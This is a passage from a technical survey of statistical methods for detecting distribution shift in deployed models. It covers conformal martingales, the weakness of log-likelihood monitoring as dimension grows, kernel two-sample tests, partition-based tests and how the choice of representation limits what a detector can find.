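A single martingale started at the first observation detected nothing in any of these settings. The comparison is harsh because, with this betting function, the martingale's log-wealth falls by about 1.05 nats per observation when nothing has changed, so it would typically be down about 260 nats after 250 observations. With the betting functions in *WATCH*, log-wealth falls far more slowly.

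The 28% detection rate is more informative for operators with little data. With 250 normal observations, the theoretical limit is 180 nats, and an alarm requires only about 11. The detector still missed most changes because new vectors keep joining the comparison set. By a rough calculation, this bet stops adding evidence once about a tenth of that set comes from after the change, which takes only 28 observations when T = 250. By then, the detector has typically gained about 4 nats.

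False alarms were much rarer than the guaranteed limit of 5%. In 1,000 unchanged streams of 2,000 observations each, the single gambler raised false alarms in 0.3% and the restarted version in 0.1%. The limit also covers alarms after observation 2,000, which explains some of the gap, but a gap this large suggests that the detectors could have been more sensitive.

### Deciding when to retrain

*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses conformal martingales to decide when a deployed model needs retraining. Vovk and colleagues ran three martingales on a wine-quality dataset, with and without a change in the data. All three started rising sharply soon after the change and reached about 10^70. A multilayer perceptron, a type of neural network, lost more accuracy than the other models, and the martingales based on it grew fastest. The paper suggests retraining when one of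 the three martingales passes a threshold.

A wealth of 10^70 is 161 nats of evidence. With 64 reference vectors, the evidence can average that much only if KL(P, Q) is at least 2.5, which is equivalent to a Gaussian shift of more than two standard deviations. The result shows how quickly evidence can accumulate after a large change, but we can infer little from it about subtle changes when the reference sample is small.

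Retraining after every detected shift is wasteful if the model still works well on the new population. Prinster and colleagues designed *WATCH* to adapt to mild covariate shift and raise an alarm only when adaptation fails. It runs two martingales, one that scores the inputs alone by their distance from their nearest neighbours, and another that scores the model's error on each case, such as the gap between its prediction and the correct answer.

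When the input martingale passes a threshold, *WATCH* starts estimating how much more common each kind of input has become. It uses these estimates to weight the earlier cases in the p-value of the error martingale. For example, if a hospital's patients become younger, the errors on new patients are compared mainly with errors on earlier young patients. An alarm from the error martingale alone suggests concept shift. If both martingales respond, the likely cause is a covariate shift too severe for the weights to correct.

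The false-alarm guarantee for the weighted martingale requires the estimated weights to be exactly right, which is unrealistic when a model learns them from a small sample. The first four versions of the paper also omitted a condition from the theorem on weighted p-values. The fifth version adds the condition and gives a counterexample with three observations. Prinster and colleagues say the correction doesn't affect their practical claims.

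One test used medical expenditure data, with a third of the dataset for training, a third for comparison and a mild shift after 500 new cases. The model's prediction intervals still contained the correct answer at least 90% of the time, as intended. The standard martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, while the weighted one did not. On small photographs with altered brightness, the weighted martingale stayed below its threshold for mild and moderate changes and crossed it for severe ones.

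For concept shift, Prinster and colleagues compared detection delays with those of sequential tests that track how often the prediction intervals miss the correct answer. Each figure below is an average over 200 runs.

| Dataset | *WATCH*, 1% lifetime limit | Interval test, 1% lifetime limit | *WATCH*, ARL0 of 20,000 | Interval test, ARL0 of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
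| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

*WATCH* was more than three times as fast under the lifetime guarantee. With a target ARL0, its advantage was smaller, and it had none on the bike-sharing data. The standard martingale was about as fast as the weighted one throughout, so the speed comes from betting on ranks, and the weights mainly prevent unnecessary alarms.

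The error martingale needs the correct answer for every new case, so an operator who receives no labels can run only the input martingale.

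## Why likelihood monitoring weakens as dimension grows

In the betting methods, a distance-based score kept only about 1 of the 32 nats of evidence available for the 16-dimensional shift. Log-likelihood monitoring, a popular way of detecting changes in multivariate data, has the same weakness.

1. Fit a probability density to the reference sample, such as a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians.
2. For each new vector x, compute the log-likelihood L(x), which is the logarithm of the fitted density at x. It is high where normal data are common and low where they are rare.
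3. Compare recent values of L with earlier ones, using any test for a single variable, and raise an alarm if they differ too much.

Likelihood monitoring turns a 16-dimensional problem into a one-dimensional one, for which good tests exist. It can also detect a change in the correlation between coordinates, which separate monitors on each coordinate would miss.

For a Gaussian density, the log-likelihood is

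L(x) = constant − D²(x)/2,

where D is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean. The detector therefore tracks how far each vector is from the centre of the normal data, but not in which direction. If the classifier's inputs are Gaussian, D² averages 16 with a standard deviation of 5.7. A mean shift with an sKL of 1 raises the average to 17.

### The detectability loss theorem

Alippi and colleagues study changes that rotate and translate the data, so that q(x) = p(Rx + v) for some rotation matrix R and vector v. They measure how easily L reveals a change by the signal-to-noise ratio

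SNR = (E_P[L] − E_Q[L])² / (Var_P[L] + Var_Q[L]),

which is the square of an ordinary t-statistic, apart from a factor for sample size. If P is Gaussian, their theorem gives

SNR ≤ 2·sKL²/d.

The numerator depends on how far the average log-likelihood falls after the change. Rotating or translating a distribution doesn't make it more or less concentrated, so vectors from Q have the same average log density under q as vectors from P have under p. The fall is therefore

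E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = E_Q[log q] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q, P).

This is one of the two terms in sKL, and the other can't be negative, so the fall is at most sKL. (Alippi and colleagues reach the same inequality by a change of variables.)

When nothing has changed, D² follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, so its variance is 2d. L contains −D²/2, so the variance of L is d/2. Dropping the variance under Q from the denominator can only raise the ratio, so the ratio is at most sKL²/(d/2), the bound in the theorem.

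The variance of a Gaussian log-likelihood in d dimensions is d/2 regardless of how the coordinates are correlated, as long as none is an exact linear combination of the others. A 17th coordinate that nearly duplicates the 16th therefore adds as much noise as an independent one.

The bound is loose. For a pure mean shift, the log-likelihood falls by only sKL/2, and the exact ratio is sKL²/(4(d + sKL)), roughly an eighth of the bound. Both the bound and the exact ratio fall in proportion to 1/d once d is large.

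The argument extends to non-Gaussian data with independent coordinates. L is then a sum of d independent terms, one for each coordinate, so its variance is the sum of their variances. A Gaussian coordinate contributes 1/2, while a Laplace coordinate, which has heavier tails, contributes 1. The bound on the numerator doesn't depend on the Gaussian assumption, so the ratio's upper limit still falls as d grows, in proportion to 1/d if the coordinates contribute similar amounts.

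### Experiments with a fixed sKL

Alippi and colleagues tested the theorem on Gaussian data in 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 dimensions, with 10,000 runs for each dimension. Each run used 500 vectors from before a change and 500 from after it, with an sKL of 1 between the two distributions. They compared the two sets of log-likelihoods with a one-sided t-test, which detects a fall in the mean, and with the Lepage test, which uses ranks to detect changes in location or spread. Both tests had a 5% false positive rate.

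The power of both tests fell substantially as the dimension d grew, even when the detector used the true density. It fell further when the researchers estimated the density from 100·d additional vectors, and further still when they used 100 vectors regardless of dimension. Estimation error from a small sample therefore adds to the loss but isn't its basic cause.

The size of the basic loss is easy to calculate for a pure mean shift. With windows of 500 and a known density, the t-test would have a power of about 86% in 16 dimensions, 40% in 64 and 25% in 128. (The simulated changes also included rotations, so these figures are only a guide to the experiment.)

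Having to estimate the density matters more for the classifier, which has only 64 reference vectors. By a rough calculation, fitting a 16-dimensional Gaussian to them raises the variance of a new vector's log-likelihood from 8 to about 22. The fitted covariance also exaggerates the shift, increasing the average fall in log-likelihood from 0.5 to about 0.7, but the signal-to-noise ratio still drops by about a third.

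Alippi and colleagues then used two real datasets, one with 11 laboratory measurements on each of 3,258 white wines and the other with 50 measurements on each of 93,108 particle events. For each d, they picked d measurements at random, fitted a Gaussian mixture to 200·d vectors and inserted a change with an sKL of about 1 halfway through a stream of 1,000. They repeated this 5,000 times. Power fell steadily as d grew on both datasets. They report that it had almost halved at around ten dimensions, and conclude that the problem isn't confined to very high-dimensional data.

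This is a much steeper fall than the Gaussian theory predicts. For a pure mean shift with windows of 500, the formula gives a power of 96% in ten dimensions. The mixtures probably explain part of the difference. Each cluster has its own typical log-likelihood, so L varies with the cluster each vector comes from, even when nothing has changed. Approximating the mixture's log-likelihood by averaging over all the Gaussians also gave a larger variance and less power than using only the best-fitting one. The sKL of these changes is also uncertain, because the researchers could compute it only for a fitted mixture and not for the real data.

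### Changes that don't become harder to detect

The theorem compares changes with the same sKL, but adding a coordinate to a real system can raise the sKL. If every coordinate shifts by a quarter of a standard deviation, the sKL is 1 in 16 dimensions and 8 in 128. The log-likelihood then falls by d/32 on average, while its standard deviation grows only as √d. A detector that knew P would need about 200 observations to find the change reliably in 16 dimensions, but only about 25 in 128. Alippi and colleagues give the same explanation for an earlier experiment in which outliers became easier to detect as the dimension grew.

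For a mean shift, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to sKL/√d. Going from 16 to 32 coordinates therefore improves the ratio only if it raises the sKL by more than 41%.

*Change Detection in Multivariate Data* (Boracchi, 2016) gives examples of added features both worsening and improving detection. In a task to find defects in images of nanofibres, the detector started with two features learned from normal images. Adding average brightness, variance and a measure of roughness made detection progressively worse. Boracchi suspects that these features contained little new information about the defects, though a poor density estimate or too few training samples could also explain the decline. In another task, on images of textures, two learned features performed badly and adding a third gave the best results.

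The theorem also excludes changes in scale, since it allows only rotations and translations. Boracchi says an operator can detect them by monitoring the length of each vector. For Gaussian data, the log-likelihood itself detects them well. If the standard deviation of each of 128 coordinates rises by 6.4%, the sKL is 1 and the average log-likelihood falls by about 8.5, slightly more than its standard deviation of 8. A mean shift with the same sKL lowers the average by only 0.5. With P known, about six observations would be enough to detect the change in scale with 80% power, a number that hardly depends on the dimension.

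A small increase in the spread of every coordinate moves most vectors away from the centre. But a mean shift moves vectors on one side of the centre outward and those on the other side inward, so most of its effect on their distances from the centre cancels out.

### Three detectors for the same mean shift

Running other detectors on the same data can separate the weakness of the log-likelihood from the difficulty of the problem. Suppose P is a known 128-dimensional Gaussian and the change is a pure mean shift with an sKL of 1. If we standardize the data so that the coordinates are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the shift has length 1.

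If the test statistic is roughly Gaussian, a one-sided test with a 5% false positive rate has 80% power when the change moves the statistic by 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard deviations. This determines the number of observations, n, that each detector needs.

If the operator knows the direction of the shift, they can measure each vector's position along it. This gives a number with standard deviation 1, whose mean rises from 0 to 1 when the shift occurs. The average of n such numbers has standard deviation 1/√n, so √n must be 2.487 and n is about 6, regardless of the other 127 dimensions.

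Each log-likelihood falls by 0.5 on average and has a standard deviation of √(128/2) = 8. The mean log-likelihood of n samples has a standard deviation of 8/√n. Detecting this drop therefore requires √n = 2.487 × 8/0.5 = 39.8, so n is about 1,580.

**Squared length of the mean shift.** The operator averages the n standardized vectors to get x̄ and computes n‖x̄‖². If nothing has changed, this is a sum of d squared standard Gaussians, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), which is 16 here. The shift adds n·sKL = n to the mean. This increase must reach 2.487 standard deviations, so n = 2.487 × 16, or about 40.

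| Detector | Observations needed | d = 16 | d = 128 | d = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known direction | 6.2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Squared length of the mean shift | 3.5·√d | 14 | 40 | 110 |
| Mean log-likelihood | 12.4·d | 200 | 1,580 | 12,700 |

The √d in the middle row appears because the direction of the shift is unknown. *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing* (2010) has the same term in its power formula, which divides the squared length of the shift by √(2 tr(Σ²)), where Σ is the covariance matrix. For standardized data, tr(Σ²) is d.

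The figures for the squared length are slightly too low because they ignore the variance that the shift adds to the statistic. *Finite Sample t-Tests for High-Dimensional Means* (Li, 2022) includes this variance. Including it raises the requirement from 40 to about 45 in 128 dimensions and from 14 to about 19 in 16 dimensions, but makes almost no difference to the figures for the log-likelihood.

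Without this correction, the number of observations for the mean log-likelihood is exactly the square of the number for the squared length. This follows from an identity for the standardized vectors:

Σ‖x_i‖² = n‖x̄‖² + Σ‖x_i − x̄‖².

The log-likelihood detector measures the left-hand side, apart from a constant and a factor of −1/2. A mean shift affects only the first term on the right, the squared-length statistic. The second term contains no information about the shift but accounts for a fraction (n − 1)/n of the variance, so the log-likelihood detector has the same signal as the squared length with √n times as much noise. It is noisier because it squares the noise in each vector before averaging, while the squared length is computed after averaging has removed most of the noise.

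In their conclusion, Alippi and colleagues describe the loss of power as a limitation of monitoring the log-likelihood. This is more accurate than their statement elsewhere that the detection problem itself becomes "intrinsically more challenging" as the dimension grows. For mean shifts, the comparison doesn't support that statement in general, since an operator who knows the direction of the shift needs six observations in any dimension. QuantTree also lost power with dimension at a fixed sKL, but this theorem doesn't cover that result because QuantTree's statistic uses bin counts.

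This weakness comes from scoring vectors under the old density alone, not from likelihood methods in general. If the operator also fits a Gaussian with a shifted mean to the new vectors and compares the two likelihoods, the log of their ratio is n‖x̄‖²/2, which gives the same test as the squared length of the sample mean. *Change detection in streaming multivariate data using likelihood detectors* similarly derives Hotelling's T² from log-likelihoods.

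For the classifier, the choice of statistic matters even with small samples. Suppose it has 64 reference vectors, a batch of 32 and a known covariance, and the shift again has an sKL of 1. A test based on the squared distance between the two sample means has a power of about 85% in 16 dimensions, similar to the MMD test, but only about 37% in 128. The mean log-likelihood would have a power of 27% in 16 dimensions and 10% in 128, even if the operator knew P exactly.

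### What partial knowledge is worth

An operator who has some idea of the shift's direction can do better than the √d law. In *Efficiency of change point tests in high dimensional settings*, Aston and Kirch (2014) give the example of an economist who expects a recession to hurt some companies and help others. They show that, for standardized data, the power of a test along a guessed direction depends on the cosine of the angle between the guess and the true shift.

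If the angle between the guessed and true directions of the shift is θ, the test needs about 6.2/cos²θ observations. In 128 dimensions, this is fewer than the 45 needed for the squared length as long as θ is below about 68 degrees. In 16 dimensions, the limit is about 55 degrees. A rough guess can therefore be very useful, but the test cannot detect a shift at right angles to it.

Aston and Kirch use a randomly chosen direction as their worst case. The smallest detectable shift grows by a factor of d^(1/4) from a test along the correct direction to one that uses all directions, and by another d^(1/4) to a test along a random direction. The number of observations needed to detect a given shift grows with the square of these factors, so each step multiplies it by √d. A test along a random direction therefore needs observations in proportion to d, as the mean log-likelihood does.

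The shift may also affect only a few coordinates, without the operator knowing which. Li shows that the squared-length test can lose its power when such a shift is weak, because the unaffected coordinates contribute only noise. A test based on the largest change in any single coordinate avoids most of that noise. *Two-Sample High Dimensional Mean Test Based On Prepivots* (2020) compares the two types and finds that the shift its own test needs in each coordinate grows logarithmically with dimension, similar to a maximum test and much more slowly than for the squared-length test.

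In the 128-dimensional example, a maximum test would need about 19 observations if the whole shift were in one coordinate, fewer than a squared-length test would need. The maximum test would need about 220 if the shift were spread evenly over all 128 coordinates.

### When the covariance is unknown

The three-detector comparison assumes that the operator knows the covariance and can standardize the data correctly. With 64 reference vectors, this is realistic only in low dimensions. In 128 dimensions, the covariance matrix estimated from them has no inverse, so the Gaussian log-likelihood and the Mahalanobis length are undefined. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) describes how Hotelling's test, which uses the inverse of the estimated covariance, already performs poorly when the dimension is only slightly smaller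 than the number of observations.

The 2010 gene-set test avoids inverting the covariance matrix Σ by measuring the shift in the data's original units. It requires an estimate of only one number, tr(Σ²). But it gives a shift along a direction that normally varies little the same weight as an equally long shift along a noisy one, so it can miss changes that would be obvious in standardized data.

Estimating even a single number, tr(Σ²), can raise a test's false positive rate when the sample is very small. Li simulated tests of whether a mean was zero, with 4 to 30 vectors in 200 to 1,000 dimensions and a target false positive rate of 5%. With four vectors, a one-sample version of the 2010 test had false positive rates between 11% and 15%. Li's version uses a t-distribution to account for the uncertainty in tr(Σ²), and its rates stayed between 4% and 7% at every sample size, for both Gaussian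 and heavier-tailed data. However, the theory behind it requires a high dimension and many directions that each contribute a small share of the variance.

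## Dimension limits for detectors that assume no form of change

The √d law applies to detectors that test only for a shift in the mean. Detectors meant to catch any kind of change have a steeper limit, which Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama (2016) derive in *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality*, extending a result that Ingster proved in one dimension.

### The worst case for smooth densities

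The theorem assumes that the old and new vectors are independent draws from densities p and q on the unit cube [0, 1]^d. Both densities have a known smoothness s. With s = 1, neither density can change faster than a fixed rate L from one point to another, and a larger s puts similar limits on higher derivatives. The L2 distance measures the size of the change:

‖p − q‖ = √∫(p(x) − q(x))² dx.

Let n be the size of the smaller sample. If the distance is below c·n^(−2s/(4s+d)), where c depends only on s, d and L, then no test works well against every such change. Its worst-case probability of a false alarm and its worst-case probability of a miss add up to at least 1/2. (For a test that ignores the data, they add up to 1.)

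Halving the smallest detectable distance therefore takes 2^(2+d/(2s)) times as much data.

| Dimension | Data needed to halve the distance, s = 1 | Data needed to halve the distance, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 times | 4.8 times |
| 16 | 1,024 times | 16 times |
| 20 | 4,096 times | 23 times |

By comparison, detecting a mean shift half as large takes four times as much data in any dimension. Because n is the size of the smaller sample, an operator with 64 reference vectors can't overcome the limit by collecting more vectors from deployment.

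The proof constructs a change that is very hard to find. It divides the cube into κ^d cells and adds a ripple to the density in each cell, raising it in one part and lowering it by the same amount in another. A coin toss decides which part is raised. The ripples don't alter the expected count in any cell, and a single vector in a cell gives no evidence of the change, because either part was equally likely to be raised. Only vectors that share a cell provide evidence, and these are rare when there are many cells.

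Ripples of width 1/κ and height ε are undetectable as long as ε² is below roughly κ^(d/2)/n, so narrower ripples can be taller and still go undetected. But smoothness limits their height to about κ^(−s). The two limits are equal at κ = n^(2/(4s+d)), which gives the rate in the theorem.

Arias-Castro and colleagues also show that a chi-squared test on a regular grid achieves this rate, apart from a constant factor, if the grid divides each axis into κ intervals, with κ rounded down to a whole number. With s = 1 and 64 vectors in each sample, κ is 4 in two dimensions, which gives 16 bins. In 16 dimensions κ rounds down to 1, so the grid has only one bin and the test can't detect any change. Splitting each axis in two would require 1,024 vectors in each sample. The theorem describes how the limit scales and doesn't give exact sample sizes, but 64 vectors are clearly very few for this purpose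 in 16 dimensions.

The operator may do better if both distributions lie on the same smooth surface of lower dimension d₀, because d₀ then replaces d in the rate. For 16 numbers that vary in only two ways, halving the distance takes 8 times as much data instead of 1,024 times. This result doesn't cover changes that move the data off the surface, which Arias-Castro and colleagues set aside as a different problem.

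The theorem limits what a detector can guarantee, and real shifts are unlikely to look like millions of random ripples. Many papers claim that their tests need only four times as much data to detect a change half as large, whatever the dimension. This is true if the change keeps the same shape as it gets weaker. Arias-Castro and colleagues find that condition hard to justify as a standard, because an operator who knows neither P nor Q doesn't know the shape. Their objection seems right for a detector advertised as catching everything, but ordinary shifts may still be detectable in 16 dimensions.

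### Why distances become less informative

In high dimensions, random vectors are all about equally far apart. If the d coordinates are independent standard Gaussians, the squared distance between two vectors averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). The standard deviation is 35% of the average in 16 dimensions, 12.5% in 128 and 4.4% in 1,024.

A mean shift with an sKL of 1 adds only 1 to the average squared distance between an old vector and a new one, raising it from 32 to 33 in 16 dimensions and from 2,048 to 2,049 in 1,024 dimensions. A Gaussian kernel converts these distances into similarities, which are also almost equal. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero only when P and Q are identical, but Song notes that this guarantees identification but not power.

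The error in estimating the MMD has a bound that doesn't depend on the dimension d, but a kernel test can still lose power if the MMD itself shrinks as d grows. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) note that this bound is partly why many people believed dimension didn't affect kernel tests.

The choice of simulated change had also misled people about the effect of dimension. If the mean of a Gaussian moves from the origin to (1, 1, …, 1), the Kullback-Leibler divergence is d/2, so the change gets easier to detect with every added coordinate. If the mean moves to (1, 0, …, 0), the divergence stays at 1/2. One earlier study used the first kind of shift and found that power hardly fell with dimension, while another used the second and found that it fell quickly. Reddi and colleagues argue that a fair comparison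 holds the divergence constant, which is also the idea behind fixing the sKL.

Under that rule, power fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried, both for shifts in the means of Gaussian and Laplace data and for a change in the variance of one coordinate. The usual bandwidth, the median distance, worked best for the Gaussian shift, but wider kernels did better for the Laplace shift. For an sKL of 1, their formula for the Gaussian case gives a squared MMD of about 0.018 in 16 dimensions, 0.0024 in 128 and 0.0003 in 1,024.

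These figures exaggerate the loss because the noise in the estimate also shrinks. With the median bandwidth, the squared MMD falls in proportion to 1/d and the standard deviation of its estimate in proportion to 1/√d, so their ratio falls only as 1/√d, which is the same √d law as before.

### The √d law with a finite reference sample

Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015) prove a more precise version in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs for Kernel and Distance based High Dimensional Two Sample Testing*. For n old and n new vectors with independent coordinates of equal variance, a weak mean shift and a test at level α, the power is approximately

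Φ(−z_α + n·Ψ²/√(8d)),

where z_α is the usual Gaussian threshold (1.645 for 5%) and Ψ is the length of the shift in standard deviations, so Ψ² is the sKL for Gaussian data. The Gaussian-kernel MMD, energy distance and a test designed only for means all have this power. It is also the best that any test can guarantee when the shift could point in any direction. A kernel test therefore sacrifices nothing against mean shifts by also looking for other changes. The proof requires a bandwidth wider than the median, although the experiments suggest that the result holds at the median as well.

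For samples of different sizes, the effective sample size Nν/(N + ν) replaces n/2, and the power becomes Φ(−z_α + Nν/(N + ν)·Ψ²/√(2d)). With 64 reference vectors and a batch of 32, the effective sample size is 21.3, and it cannot exceed 64 however large the batch is. The table gives the smallest sKL that such a test detects 80% of the time at a 5% false positive rate. These values come from a chi-square calculation that stays accurate for stronger shifts.

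| Dimension | N = 64, ν = 32 | N = 64, unlimited new data | N = 256, ν = 32 | N = 256, ν = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| 128 | 2.1 | 0.70 | 1.6 | 0.35 |
| 1,024 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 0.92 |

In 1,024 dimensions, an operator with 64 reference vectors could not reliably detect an sKL of 1 with this kind of test, no matter how long they waited.

### Which changes kernel tests respond to

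Shifts that don't change the mean can be much harder for a kernel test to detect. In *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, Yan and Zhang (2022) work out which of these shifts the test can detect as both the dimension and the sample sizes grow.

Because distances vary so little, the kernel is nearly linear over the range of distances that occur. Yan and Zhang therefore expand it as a Taylor series in the squared distance, and each term depends on different features of the data.

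- The leading terms respond to the means and to the total variance, summed over all coordinates.
- The second-order term responds to the full covariance matrix, including correlations. When only correlations change, its size is proportional to ‖Σ₁ − Σ₂‖²/d², where the numerator adds up the squared changes in all entries of the matrix. This is about 1/d if each coordinate's correlations change by a fixed amount.
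- Differences in skewness and higher moments contribute at most about 1/d².

The noise is on the order of 1/(M√d), where M is the total number of old and new vectors. The effect of a change in correlations therefore exceeds the noise only when M is at least on the order of √d. For a change beyond the covariance, M must be at least on the order of d^(3/2).

| Dimension | √d, the scale for correlations | d^(3/2), the scale for skewness and higher moments |
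|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 128 | 11 | 1,400 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 32,000 |

These limits are order-of-magnitude estimates. The classifier has 96 vectors in total, so in 16 dimensions it is near the point where skewness starts to matter. In 128 dimensions, a kernel test with the same sample sizes could in effect detect only changes in means and covariances.

One of Yan and Zhang's simulations shows how often a kernel test can miss a change. The data were 800-dimensional Gaussians whose coordinates were independent before the change and correlated after it, with a correlation of 0.7 between neighbouring coordinates, 0.49 between coordinates two places apart, and so on. By their formula, which closely matched the simulated results, a test at the 5% level has a power of about 9% with 28 vectors in each sample, 26% with 100 and 63% with 200.

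Yet this change is very large, with an sKL of nearly 770. Someone who suspected a correlation between neighbouring coordinates could multiply each coordinate by the next one and average the 799 products. For a single vector, that average would be close to 0 (give or take 0.035) before the change and close to 0.7 after it. The kernel test does badly because it combines all the distances without using any information about where the change is.

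Another simulation switched 50 independent coordinates from a Gaussian to a Poisson distribution with the same mean and variance. Poisson values are always whole numbers, so anyone looking at the data could spot the change immediately. But the kernel tests' power barely exceeded their false positive rate when M was small compared with 50^(3/2), or about 350.

In high dimensions, tests with permutation thresholds can still miss some kinds of change. Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, study tests calibrated by shuffling the data, with low or medium sample sizes. They find that energy distance and the MMD respond mainly to changes in each coordinate's mean and variance. A test based on L1 distance, which sums absolute differences over the coordinates, can also respond to other changes in a single coordinate's distribution. None of these tests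 is reliable when every coordinate keeps its distribution and only the dependence between coordinates changes.

The kernel and its bandwidth matter for changes in correlation, though not for mean shifts. At the bandwidth Yan and Zhang used in the correlation simulation, the Gaussian and Laplace kernels have the same power against such changes, while energy distance has half their signal-to-noise ratio. Halving the Gaussian kernel's width σ quadruples its ratio, so it needs about a quarter as many vectors. But the operator can't keep narrowing the kernel, because the MMD falls exponentially with dimension when the bandwidth is too small, as Reddi and colleagues show.

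Yan and Zhang's theory also assumes that no single direction accounts for a large share of the variance. This excludes data in which one common factor, such as overall brightness in images, moves every coordinate.

### How many coordinates a partition uses

A partition fails more simply, because it ignores most of the coordinates. QuantTree with K bins uses at most K − 1 coordinates, so with 32 bins and 1,000 coordinates, it ignores at least 969. If the ignored coordinates are independent of the others, the bin counts can't reveal a change confined to them. Song proves more generally that if a change doesn't alter the distribution of a fixed summary of each observation, a test based on that summary can't have power above its false positive rate.

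QuantTree chooses its coordinates at random, so whether it uses a changed one is a matter of luck.

| Changed coordinates out of 1,000 | Chance that 31 random cuts use at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 100 | 96% |

A detector that cuts on a changed coordinate may still miss the change, since the other 30 of its 31 cuts may fall on unchanged coordinates. Extra bins can't help much when the reference sample is small. If each bin must hold at least one vector, 64 vectors allow at most 64 bins, which use at most 63 coordinates.

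If the data is randomly rotated first, every cut depends on a mixture of all 1,000 coordinates, so the detector doesn't miss any coordinate entirely. But the cuts still cover at most 31 directions out of 1,000. For a mean shift, those directions contain about 3.1% of the sKL on average.

Suppose one coordinate shifts by ten standard deviations, which gives an sKL of 100. Without rotation, the detector has a 97% chance of missing that coordinate. A random rotation typically retains an sKL of about 3, enough for a reasonable chance of detection. If the shift is only one standard deviation, rotation leaves an sKL of about 0.03, which is almost useless, whereas without rotation the detector still has a 3% chance of capturing the whole shift.

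A random rotation doesn't raise the false alarm rate because it doesn't depend on the reference sample. PCA can detect a change better if the change lies along the directions it finds, but 64 reference vectors vary in at most 63 directions. In the remaining directions, at least 937 of the 1,000, every reference vector has the same coordinate, so QuantTree can't sort them.

Bins defined by Euclidean balls use every coordinate without a rotation, but they depend on distances from a centre, which have the same weakness as the distances in a kernel test.

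### Dense and sparse changes

The largest difference in any single coordinate is a better statistic than a sum when only a few coordinates change, but its detection threshold rises with the number of coordinates, d. Among 16 unchanged coordinates, the largest standardized difference in means exceeds 2.96 about 5% of the time. The threshold for the same 5% rate is 3.55 with 128 coordinates and 4.06 with 1,024. It grows roughly as √(2 log d), so the amount of data needed grows only as log d.

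The table shows how many new vectors each of the two statistics needs for 80% power at a 5% false positive rate. The numbers are for 64 reference vectors, Gaussian data with a known covariance, and a mean shift with an sKL of 1.

| Dimension | Sum over all coordinates, any mean shift | Largest coordinate, shift in one coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 27 | 19 |
| 128 | 150 | 28 |
| 1,024 | Unlimited data is not enough | 38 |

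The advantage disappears if the shift is dense. As calculated earlier, the largest-coordinate test needs an effective sample size of about 220 to detect an evenly spread shift in 128 dimensions, which is more than 64 reference vectors can provide.

An operator who doesn't know which kind of change to expect can run both tests, each at a 2.5% false positive rate. In 128 dimensions, this raises the effective sample size needed only slightly, from 45 to about 51 for the sum and from 19 to about 21 for the largest coordinate.

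Some statistics fall between these extremes. In *Online Multivariate Changepoint Detection*, Pishchagina, Romano and colleagues (2023) compute likelihood ratios that allow a chosen number of coordinates to change at an unknown time. Their exact algorithm becomes impractical above about five dimensions, so they use an approximation for higher dimensions. The method requires a model such as a Gaussian or Poisson distribution, although they suggest it could also speed up e-detectors.

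All these tests compare coordinates one at a time, so they are not designed to find changes in correlation. Testing every pair is possible, but 1,000 coordinates form 499,500 pairs. With that many tests, 64 reference vectors and unlimited new data, a pair that was uncorrelated before the change would need a correlation of about 0.6 afterward just to reach the 5% threshold.

### Fewer reference vectors than dimensions

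The calculations for mean shifts assume that the operator knows the covariance. Hotelling's test instead uses the inverse of an estimated covariance. Ramdas and colleagues explain that the inverse has on the order of d² entries, far too many to estimate accurately when d is close to the number of vectors. Bai and Saranadasa proved in 1996 that the test then loses nearly all its power.

The results below come from a rough calculation for Gaussian data, using the classifier's 64 old and 32 new vectors and a mean shift with an sKL of 1.

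| Dimension | Power with a known covariance | Power of Hotelling's test |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 85% | 77% |
| 64 | 52% | 22% |
| 90 | 44% | 8% |
| 95 or more | Falls slowly | Undefined |

In 16 dimensions, having to estimate the covariance reduces the test's power only slightly. By 90 dimensions, the test is barely better than an alarm that goes off at random 5% of the time. Its false positive rate is still correct, so the operator would get no warning that the test had lost its power.

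When the dimension d is larger than the total number of vectors, the estimated variance is zero in some directions, and the operator can't tell whether the data normally vary a little or not at all along each one. A test therefore can't give extra weight to a small shift along a direction of low variance.

The operator can avoid inverting the covariance matrix by using the squared distance between the sample means in the data's original units, as in the 2010 gene-set test. Ramdas and colleagues also describe a compromise by Srivastava and Du, which divides each coordinate by its own estimated variance. This requires only d variance estimates and stops a coordinate with a large scale from dominating, but it doesn't correct for correlations.

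Ignoring correlations can reduce a detector's power. The noise in the squared distance is proportional to √tr(Σ²). For 128 coordinates with variance 1, tr(Σ²) is 128 if they are independent and 4,192 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Detecting the same shift in the means therefore takes an effective sample size about 5.7 times as large in the correlated case, and with 64 reference vectors, no amount of new data may be enough. A permutation test would keep the false positive rate at its target in both cases, but it can't recover the lost power.

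## Choosing what to monitor: inputs, outputs or activations

A detector can only detect a shift that changes the distribution of its representation, the form in which it receives data. Otherwise, by Song's result on fixed summaries, its power can't exceed its false positive rate.

Let R be a fixed function that the operator applies to each vector separately. Before the change, the values R(X₁), R(X₂), … are independent draws from one distribution. If R(X) has the same distribution under Q as under P, the values after the change are independent draws from that distribution too. The detector's data therefore have the same distribution as they would with no change, so the chance of an alarm is also the same, at most α, however much data the operator collects and whichever test they use.

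### What a representation can hide

Suppose the operator keeps only the four highest-variance principal components out of 16. If a discarded component normally has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its mean moves by 0.3, the shift has an sKL of 9 and would be obvious in the full data. The detector can't detect it because the four retained values don't change.

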